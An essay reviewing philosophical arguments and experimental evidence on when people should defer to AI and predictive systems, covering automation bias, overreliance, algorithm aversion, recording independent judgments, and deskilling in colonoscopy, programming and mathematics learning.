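Any expert can overlook something a layperson knows, but Lange expects users of a successful machine to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. People can also get stuck in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. Lackey gives the example of a person who was raised among white supremacists and judges their teachings by standards she learned from them. Software that selects what people read can have a similar effect without their noticing, and Lange adds that machines don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might put users on guard. Finally, a person who sets aside her own reasons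 may get none in return, because many AI systems give only a result.

In one of Lackey's cases, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague has said so. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey concludes that she shouldn't flatly assert it as his doctor. A doctor who passes on a model's result without knowing the reasons for it has the same problem, however accurate the model is.

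Some machines do give warning signs. Anyone can recalculate New York's bail score, and a user who sees a forecast of 55% knows that the answer is uncertain. A machine's error rate is also often easier to measure than a doctor's. A more serious worry is that a machine may overlook a crucial fact, because the resulting forecast looks like any other.

Lange proposes that people defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference if any of these conditions holds:

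1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He presents this as a weighing view, but when none of the conditions holds, the user simply defers. In practice, this is close to Grundmann's position, which also lets people question an authority's credentials and assumes that the authority has considered their evidence. On both views, users must be able to tell when an exception applies.

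To check the first condition, a judge can look up where a tool was tested, if the developers have published this, but may not realise that local defendants differ from those in the test. Defendants did differ in some places that used the Public Safety Assessment, and a judge could not have known this from an individual score.

Recurring errors are hard for one person to detect because she sees too few outcomes. Suppose a model's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 80%. A doctor who learns the outcomes of 20 cases should expect four errors instead of two, but she has about a one in five chance of seeing two or fewer. A hospital that tracks 2,000 cases should expect about 400 errors instead of 200, and would almost certainly notice the change.

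Users can easily see that another authority disagrees, but they also need to know how reliable that authority is. The person who is right 70% of the time is not comparable to the machine in reliability, so her disagreement does not meet the third condition. Agreement between two systems may not be reassuring, since systems trained on the same records can share the same faults.

Individuals are best placed to judge the fourth condition. A New York judge can read the score's eight factors and see that none covers a defendant due to have surgery on the day of his hearing. A doctor could not check the heart attack model this way, because it drew on thousands of facts. Even with a short list, judges may mistakenly give extra weight to something the score already includes, as those in New York seem to have done.

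An individual user therefore needs an institution that tests the system locally, records its errors and publishes what it finds. Lange concedes that few current systems will easily meet his standards, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results. Even with better models, a user would still need to know whether a model is accurate for her own cases.

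### What disagreements reveal

Following the machine in the 90% and 70% example gives the most right answers but doesn't show which ten are wrong. Suppose the person writes down her answer before she sees the machine's, and a reviewer then establishes the truth in the 34 cases where they disagree. The reviewer will find seven of the machine's ten errors, while reviewing 34 cases at random would find only three or four. If the person copies the machine, there are no disagreements to show the reviewer which cases to check. Before any review, the hospital's accuracy is 90% whether she copies the machine or records her own answer and then defers, so the hospital couldn't tell from its accuracy that copying had removed this way of finding errors.

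If the review comes early enough to change the decisions, accuracy rises to 97%. But the reviewer needs new information, such as a further test. Suppose the hospital instead asks a second person, who is also right 70% of the time and makes independent errors, to settle each disagreement. She will get about 24 of the 34 cases right, compared with the machine's 27, and overall accuracy will fall to about 87%.

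Real errors are rarely independent. A judge and a risk score may both rely on the same misleading arrest record, and a model trained on doctors' diagnoses can repeat the doctors' mistakes. A person who sees the machine's answer first may also drift towards it. If the machine and the person are both wrong in b cases out of 100, they disagree in 40 − 2b cases, and those disagreements expose 10 − b of the machine's errors. Keeping their accuracy at 90% and 70%, the results are as follows:

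| Cases where both are wrong | Disagreements | Machine errors exposed | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (independent errors) | 34 | 7 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 28 | 4 | 8.3% |
| 9 | 22 | 1 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 12.5% |

A fairly weak correlation between the person's errors and the machine's, about 0.22, reduces the number of machine errors exposed from 7 to 4. In the last row the person is wrong whenever the machine is, so reviewing their disagreements exposes none of the machine's errors. The answers they agree on are even slightly more likely to be wrong than the machine's answers overall (12.5% compared with 10%).

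A person and a machine can also make the same errors less often than chance would predict. If they were never wrong together, all ten of the machine's errors would be among their 40 disagreements. Radiologists and software may come closer to this in breast screening, where they seem to miss different kinds of cancer. A hospital choosing someone to check a machine should therefore consider both how many mistakes she makes and how they differ from the machine's.

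### Acting on one judgment and recording another

The person in the example should normally act on the machine's answer, but it's still useful for her to form and record her own. Deciding which answer to act on is separate from deciding whether to think about the case, although people often treat them as one decision when they argue about deference.

Grundmann defends replacing one's own judgment with an expert's, but he still sees value in reasoning independently. He describes an amateur mathematician who accepts theorems on an expert's word but also tries to prove them himself, "off-line", and compares his results with the expert's. Grundmann values this practice because it gives the amateur understanding and because a community whose laypeople never practised reasoning would eventually run out of experts. When people's independent answers are recorded, an institution can also use them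 to look for a machine's mistakes.

Independent judgments also give people something to fall back on. Lackey warns that a person who has always deferred to an authority will have gathered little evidence of her own if she later has to reject it. Grundmann replies that she can usually turn to other authorities, but this helps less if those authorities have been relying on the same machine.

Recording these independent judgments takes time, and people may resent working on cases that their answers won't change. An office could ask for an independent answer in one case out of ten. Out of 1,000 cases, it would expect to see 34 disagreements and find 7 of the machine's 100 errors. That might be enough to reveal a recurring fault, but the office would miss the other 93 errors. Sampling makes sense where mistakes are minor or easy to reverse. Where a mistake could jail or kill someone, it is better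 to collect an independent answer in every case and review disagreements before anyone acts. When an emergency leaves no time for review, a doctor should usually act on the more accurate answer and have someone examine the disagreement afterwards.

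## Do people notice when a system is wrong?

Doctors' disagreements with a hospital's model can reveal its errors only if the doctors sometimes disagree when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many accept it.

Accepting wrong advice is an error of commission, as when a radiologist calls a healthy breast suspicious because the software did. If she overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it, she makes an error of omission. Both errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. People can also reject good advice, which researchers call underreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as behaviour rather than a feeling, since someone may follow a system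 just to save time.

### Accepting wrong advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment that people still often cite. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

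| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 residents, also found much less automation bias among those at the higher of two training levels.

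These percentages don't apply to clinics, because the system in the experiment was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than real products are, and no patient depended on the answers. The problem may not be specific to advice from machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

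The influence of wrong advice is also easy to overestimate, because people sometimes make the same mistake as the machine without its help. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but its suggestions were visible only in some, which the researchers chose at random.

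The doctors saw a wrong leading suggestion in 51 consultations, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). In another 47 consultations, the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong but the doctors couldn't see it. Their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40%). After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the researchers estimated the gap at 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the trial was too small to show whether seeing the wrong suggestions had a large effect or none.

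The assistant helped the doctors overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the adjusted share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis was 74.6% with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison favored the assistant because doctors without it could not look anything up. At least one author was also affiliated with the assistant's maker.

Another way to isolate the effect of wrong advice is to count only the people who were right before they saw it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct first assessments at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. The experts still performed better overall with the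 AI.

Researchers often measure how far advice pulls people with this ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the expert has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced experts' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did. The AI had more influence under time pressure. Wrong advice didn't overturn correct assessments more often than it did without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

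### When the advice is right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied questions that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In their first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. The results were:

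| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They rejected wrong answers almost three times as often as correct ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart. Some of the people who followed wrong answers would have chosen the tempting answer anyway, since people without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong.

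Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The name goes a little beyond the evidence, because the experiment recorded what people asked and answered but not how hard they thought. It also makes the result sound worse than it is. If the chatbot is correct on a share r of questions, and people use it as they did here, they should get

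71.0r + 31.5(1 − r)

percent of the answers right. This is higher than 45.8 whenever r is above about 0.36. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would get about 67% right, even though they would still miss most of its mistakes. People can gain a lot from a system while being poor at catching its errors.

People's confidence should worry a hospital or a court more. It averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. In a second experiment with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not make people follow wrong answers more often (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be misled, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to be.

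### Saying "I don't know"

Someone who realises that she doesn't know the answer and can't get it from the machine can decline to give one. In an office, she might then run another test or call a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people.

Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the experiment's language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the space blank.

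Study 1a had 314 participants. Those without AI withheld 36% of their answers, and those who could consult it withheld 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the study again with 310 new people, using wrong answers saved from the first round. This time people withheld 44% of answers without AI and 3% with it.

Study 2 added money and a question about confidence. Half of the 812 participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for withholding. The other half had nothing at stake:

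| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

When nothing was at stake, 55% of the responses from people without AI were wrong answers, compared with 89% from people with AI. People without AI rated their confidence at about 30 on average and got 28% right, so on the whole they had a fair idea of how little they knew. People with AI rated their confidence at 76 on average but got only 10% right.

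The confidence ratings also help explain why money did so little to make people withhold answers. The reward for a right answer equaled the penalty for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile whenever a person's chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 when money was at stake, so by their own estimates they stood to gain by answering. In fact, they could expect to lose about 6 cents a question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI.

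Money did change how people used the advice. In Study 2, people with something at stake asked for it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those with nothing at stake. Study 3, with 843 people, included a reminder of the stakes with every question. Among participants who could consult the AI, stakes raised the share of answers withheld from 2% to 8% and the share correct from 11% to 16%. In Study 4, with 853 people, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, much as summaries now appear above search results. Stakes then raised the share withheld from 1% to 7% and the share correct from 7% to 14%. People without AI got about 27% right in both studies, with or without stakes.

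The payments therefore recovered about a third of the accuracy that people had lost by having access to AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on withholding, but stakes had a similar effect with and without it. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to use it. The results fit this view, although the payments were small and most of the loss remained.

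None of this measures the net effect of ordinary AI use. The researchers sensibly picked questions the model would get wrong, to rule out the possibility that people were wisely following a good adviser. On most questions people ask, an AI is much more likely to be right, and someone who replaces "I don't know" with a correct answer has gained something. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered the researchers' questions correctly, though they all failed on the hardest one.

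Participants also had no warning that these questions were unusual. If AI had usually given them correct answers to simple factual questions, their confidence was reasonable, though badly misplaced here. Estimating the overall effect would require knowing how often people ask questions that the AI gets wrong, and how much they gain from it on the rest. Nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct makes people say "I don't know" less often to the same extent.

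### Missing what the system did not flag

People can examine a wrong suggestion, but when a system overlooks a problem, they see nothing unusual and have to search as carefully as they would without the system to find it.

An eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes suggests that people have difficulty noticing when a system is wrong. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

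How much a drop of 32 percentage points matters depends on how many cancers the software misses. If it missed 10 of every 100, readers would miss about three that they would have caught alone. They could make up for this if the prompts raised their detection of the other 90 by about four percentage points.

The Swedish MASAI trial is a better guide to the net effect of AI support, because it used a real product on ordinary patients. AI support did not appreciably increase the number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so if the software made radiologists less watchful, its benefits seem to have made up for that. But the published results do not show how often radiologists overlooked a tumour because the software had not marked it.

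### Rejecting good advice

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for a pattern that seems to contradict most of these results. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it forecast better than people did. A doctor who abandons a good model after one memorable error has noticed the error but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

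Health professionals often accept good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 of them. Correct AI support made them far more likely to decide accurately, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline.

A randomized trial of 50 American physicians working through written cases found much less benefit. Sánchez reports that those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations. Cusacovich and colleagues note that more recent trials have found gains, which may depend on training or on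 working methods designed for collaboration.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled such findings in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, all from before the current generation of models. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This makes sense, because people who are less accurate than the AI will often be wrong about when to overrule it.

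The same people can accept wrong recommendations and reject correct ones. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each, with an AI recommendation that was correct in 10 and wrong in 11. After each case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct. They rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they reported less trust in the wrong ones.

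Which mistake is more common depends on how good the system is. If people went on accepting and rejecting advice at these rates, 1,000 recommendations would produce the following mistakes:

| Recommendations that are correct | Good advice rejected | Bad advice accepted | Total mistakes | Mistakes if people always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (as in the experiment) | 78 | 262 | 340 | 524 |
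| 75% | 124 | 125 | 249 | 250 |
| 95% | 156 | 25 | 181 | 50 |

In the experiment, the participants' judgment prevented many mistakes. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same judgment would lead to more than three times as many mistakes as always following the system's advice, because people would catch half of its 50 errors but make 156 new ones. People would probably reject less advice from such a system, particularly if they got feedback after every case. Rejecting good advice may also do more or less harm than accepting bad advice, depending on the decision. Still, the table shows why an experiment with many planted errors can make human checking look more valuable than it would be with a good system.

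### Explanations and first opinions

Designers often show users the reasons for a result to help them spot errors. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance, and sometimes increased it because people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it.

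A user can also form an opinion before seeing the machine's. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, along with a visual explanation. They asked 94 radiographers and students whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants answered first, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and later its diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence. They could change their answers after each step. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, so answering first and seeing the heatmap were not enough to protect people from its errors.

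The pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's advice, but they still changed some correct assessments when the advice was wrong. Neither experiment included a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so forming an opinion first may still have prevented some errors. Recording the first opinions also let the researchers count how many correct assessments participants abandoned after seeing the AI's advice.

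In an earlier experiment that Ghosh and colleagues describe, requiring people to consider why a system's suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but the prompts that worked best also tended to annoy people. Ghosh and colleagues tried a similar approach with 214 people reviewing an AI's plan for a writing task. Some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, so designers can't rely on users' opinions to judge which prompts work.

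Training may help too, but the evidence so far doesn't show how much. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Half of them got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the other, so the course didn't fully protect them from being misled. But every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

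### Paying for accuracy and making errors easier to check

The largest of these experiments tested several influences at once. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

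Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth, but the offer made no difference. This seems to conflict with the film experiments, where money improved accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues paid for every correct answer and charged for every wrong one, a more direct incentive than a small chance of a bonus. Their participants could also improve by asking for less advice, while someone who doesn't understand an emissions table can't solve the problem by trying harder. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payment with feedback on each answer improved performance, but wrong advice still reduced it.

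Early impressions also made little difference in Beck and colleagues' study. Participants who saw three correct figures at the start did about as well afterwards as those who saw three wrong ones. This casts some doubt on how much the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment mattered, though ten may build more trust than three.

Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and this extra work made them reject fewer. Beck and colleagues emphasise that these participants missed more errors, but the same participants also left more correct figures alone. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other participants, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Whether such a requirement is harmful depends on whether missing an error is worse than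 rejecting a correct figure.

People who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier did better than enthusiasts, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and scepticism may go with other traits that make someone a good checker, so the result doesn't show that making people more sceptical would improve their work.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of the experimental changes:

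| What was wrong with the figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Spelling error, such as swapped digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke one of the rules in the instructions | 31% |

People could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table, but they had to understand the accounting rules to catch the third. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies report emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it. People rejected this good advice, and accepted bad advice elsewhere, largely because they couldn't check it.

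This suggests that making advice easier to check could reduce both faults, whereas making people more suspicious may only reduce one while increasing the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Sánchez thinks this might explain why AI has helped more in breast screening than in open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look again at the area the software marked, but a physician checking a suggested diagnosis has to do most of the reasoning herself. The benefit of easier checking is still a hypothesis, because Beck and colleagues used only a few tables for each kind of error and did not test the same error with an easier way to check it.

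Forecasts are especially hard to verify. In most of these experiments, the right answer was already in an X-ray, a film or a table when people saw the advice. A New York judge can quickly check that a defendant's score is 14, but she cannot yet check whether he will return to court.

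## Do people lose the skill to judge without the system?

Deskilling is when people who rely on a system lose the ability to make the judgment themselves. Someone who accepts a machine's wrong answer may still be able to find the right one without it. There is reason to expect deskilling because people keep up a skill by using it, and an office that hands a decision to software takes that practice away from its staff. Beginners may never learn the skill if software does the exercises that would have taught them.

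### Practical wisdom

Aristotle's ethics supports a stronger version of this argument. He used *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, to mean the ability to weigh the details of a situation and judge how to act. He thought people first follow others who have good judgment, then decide for themselves, and acquire virtues such as generosity and fairness by making many such decisions. Suppose a charity asks a woman for money. She has to work out whether the appeal is honest, what else she must pay for this month and how this cause compares with others. It would be stingy to give nothing and lavish to bankrupt herself, and she learns to give the right amount by making decisions like this repeatedly.

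Adults get much of this practice at work, when they choose whom to hire, lend to or punish, and organisations now give these decisions to predictive systems. The argument applies even if the system is fair and accurate. A bail score that made fewer mistakes than judges would still leave judges with fewer decisions to learn from.

It also applies to rules that don't involve computers. The psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe describe the case of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge. A man who had lost his job and was panicking about feeding his family robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. The minimum sentence was two years, but Forer gave him 11 months and let him go out to work during the day. The prosecution appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and then resigned.

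Practice teaches only if people find out how their decisions turned out, which weakens the argument that losing practice means losing skill. The clinicians in Goldberg's experiment had plenty of practice, yet a formula that gave every test score equal weight did better. A judge may set bail for twenty years without ever seeing how many defendants returned to court. Taking that decision from her would remove a lot of practice but perhaps not much learning. An Aristotelian could answer that practical wisdom includes knowing what to aim for, which nobody can score against a label. That is a fair answer, but it means experiments can't test part of the claim. They have tested narrower skills, such as spotting a growth or writing a program.

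### Colonoscopy with the software on and off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of how well the doctor does this, is the percentage of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. The camera produces about 50,000 frames, and a growth may be recognisable in only a few of them, so software that draws a box around anything suspicious helps.

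In *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial* (2020), Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues randomly assigned 685 patients at three Italian centres to a colonoscopy with or without computer-aided detection software. Six experienced endoscopists did all the examinations and found adenomas in 187 of 341 patients with the software (54.8%) and 139 of 344 without it (40.4%). The gain came from adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres.

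Other results suggest a smaller benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it, and reports no improvement when Zhou's hospital tried the software. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 trial at centres that already found many adenomas, found that the software did not significantly raise the detection rate. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths.

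All of these trials measure how doctors perform with the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors perform without it after they have been exposed to it. Four Polish centres introduced detection software at the end of 2021 in a trial that used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average.

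There is no contradiction between the Italian and Polish results, since software can help a doctor while it is on and weaken her when it is off. But the evidence for the weakening is much poorer. Repici and colleagues decided by chance which patients got the software, so the two groups should have differed in little else. In Poland the two groups came from different months. To know what the software did to the doctors, one would need

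effect of the software = change at centres that introduced it − change at similar centres that did not

Budzyń and colleagues found that unaided detection fell by 6 points at centres that had introduced the software, but they had no comparable figure for centres without it. If detection had fallen by as much at those centres too, the software would not be the cause.

Other things also changed during those months. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. The later patients were slightly younger, which would make adenomas less common, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The reason for the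 examination was not recorded for more than a third of patients, so the researchers could not fully adjust for it. They also didn't know how long doctors had spent inspecting each intestine, so they couldn't tell whether busier doctors had hurried. Detection rates fell most at the centres that had the highest rates beforehand, which would also happen if those centres had just had a few unusually good months.

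The study's detection rate with the software on is also hard to interpret. The centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without the software a few months earlier. The later rates, with and without the software, would both be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas or if the doctors had become less attentive in general.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on. They also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the unaided doctors' skills had already declined. The Italian trial shows little sign of this, since its unaided rate was 40.4% and the researchers had planned for 35%. Sánchez considers the Polish finding a signal that needs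 further research, not a demonstrated effect.

### What later colonoscopy studies found

The best follow-up so far comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

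| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's skill from the first phase to the last.

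Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. This difference might reconcile the two results. Perhaps doctors rely on the software while they have it and recover their skill once it is gone. It may also matter that the experienced Norwegians got no benefit from the software, which suggests they had not relied on it much.

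The Norwegian study does not rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the true rate after the system was removed could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, given the margin of error, so a fall of 5 points is still possible. The inexperienced doctors entered the last phase an average of 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some decline. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

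A three-year study from Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), has the same difficulty comparing results over time. One centre put the software in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved.

Training with the software may build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had trained with it and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each did afterwards. The doctors who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The first group also took about a minute longer over each examination, perhaps because the software's frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. The study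 covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two naturally careful people could have produced the difference.

On the whole, the colonoscopy evidence makes lasting deskilling of experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish study alone did. A temporary lapse while the software is in use is still quite possible.

### Learning with help and taking the test alone

Experiments on learners, most of which assigned AI use at random, have found clearer harm. In Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote two pieces of code with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant, and the others had only documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used. The AI group scored about 50%, compared with roughly two-thirds for the others, as The Decoder reports. The AI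 group also took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, which was not a significant difference.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the experiment, adds that some of the successful users had it write code and then asked for explanations. However, the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers from the start. A manager therefore can't use the gap in scores to estimate how much engineers who delegate the coding would gain by changing their habits.

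A school experiment comes closer to answering that, because the researchers varied the kind of help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, classes in three grades had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints based on teachers' advice and withheld the answers.

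During practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than those with books alone, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than students who had never had access, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as those students. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". The results also mean that students can do much better work with AI while their own skill doesn't improve or declines.

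People can learn from a chatbot's hints. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who got no help improved by less than 2%.

Giving up early may explain part of the harm. Grace Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's work while they had it. Once they no longer had it, they did worse than people who had not used it and were more likely to abandon a problem. Liu thinks that people come to expect immediate answers and don't get the experience of working through difficulties. If so, using AI on one task could also keep people from learning other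 skills, because they would give up too soon.

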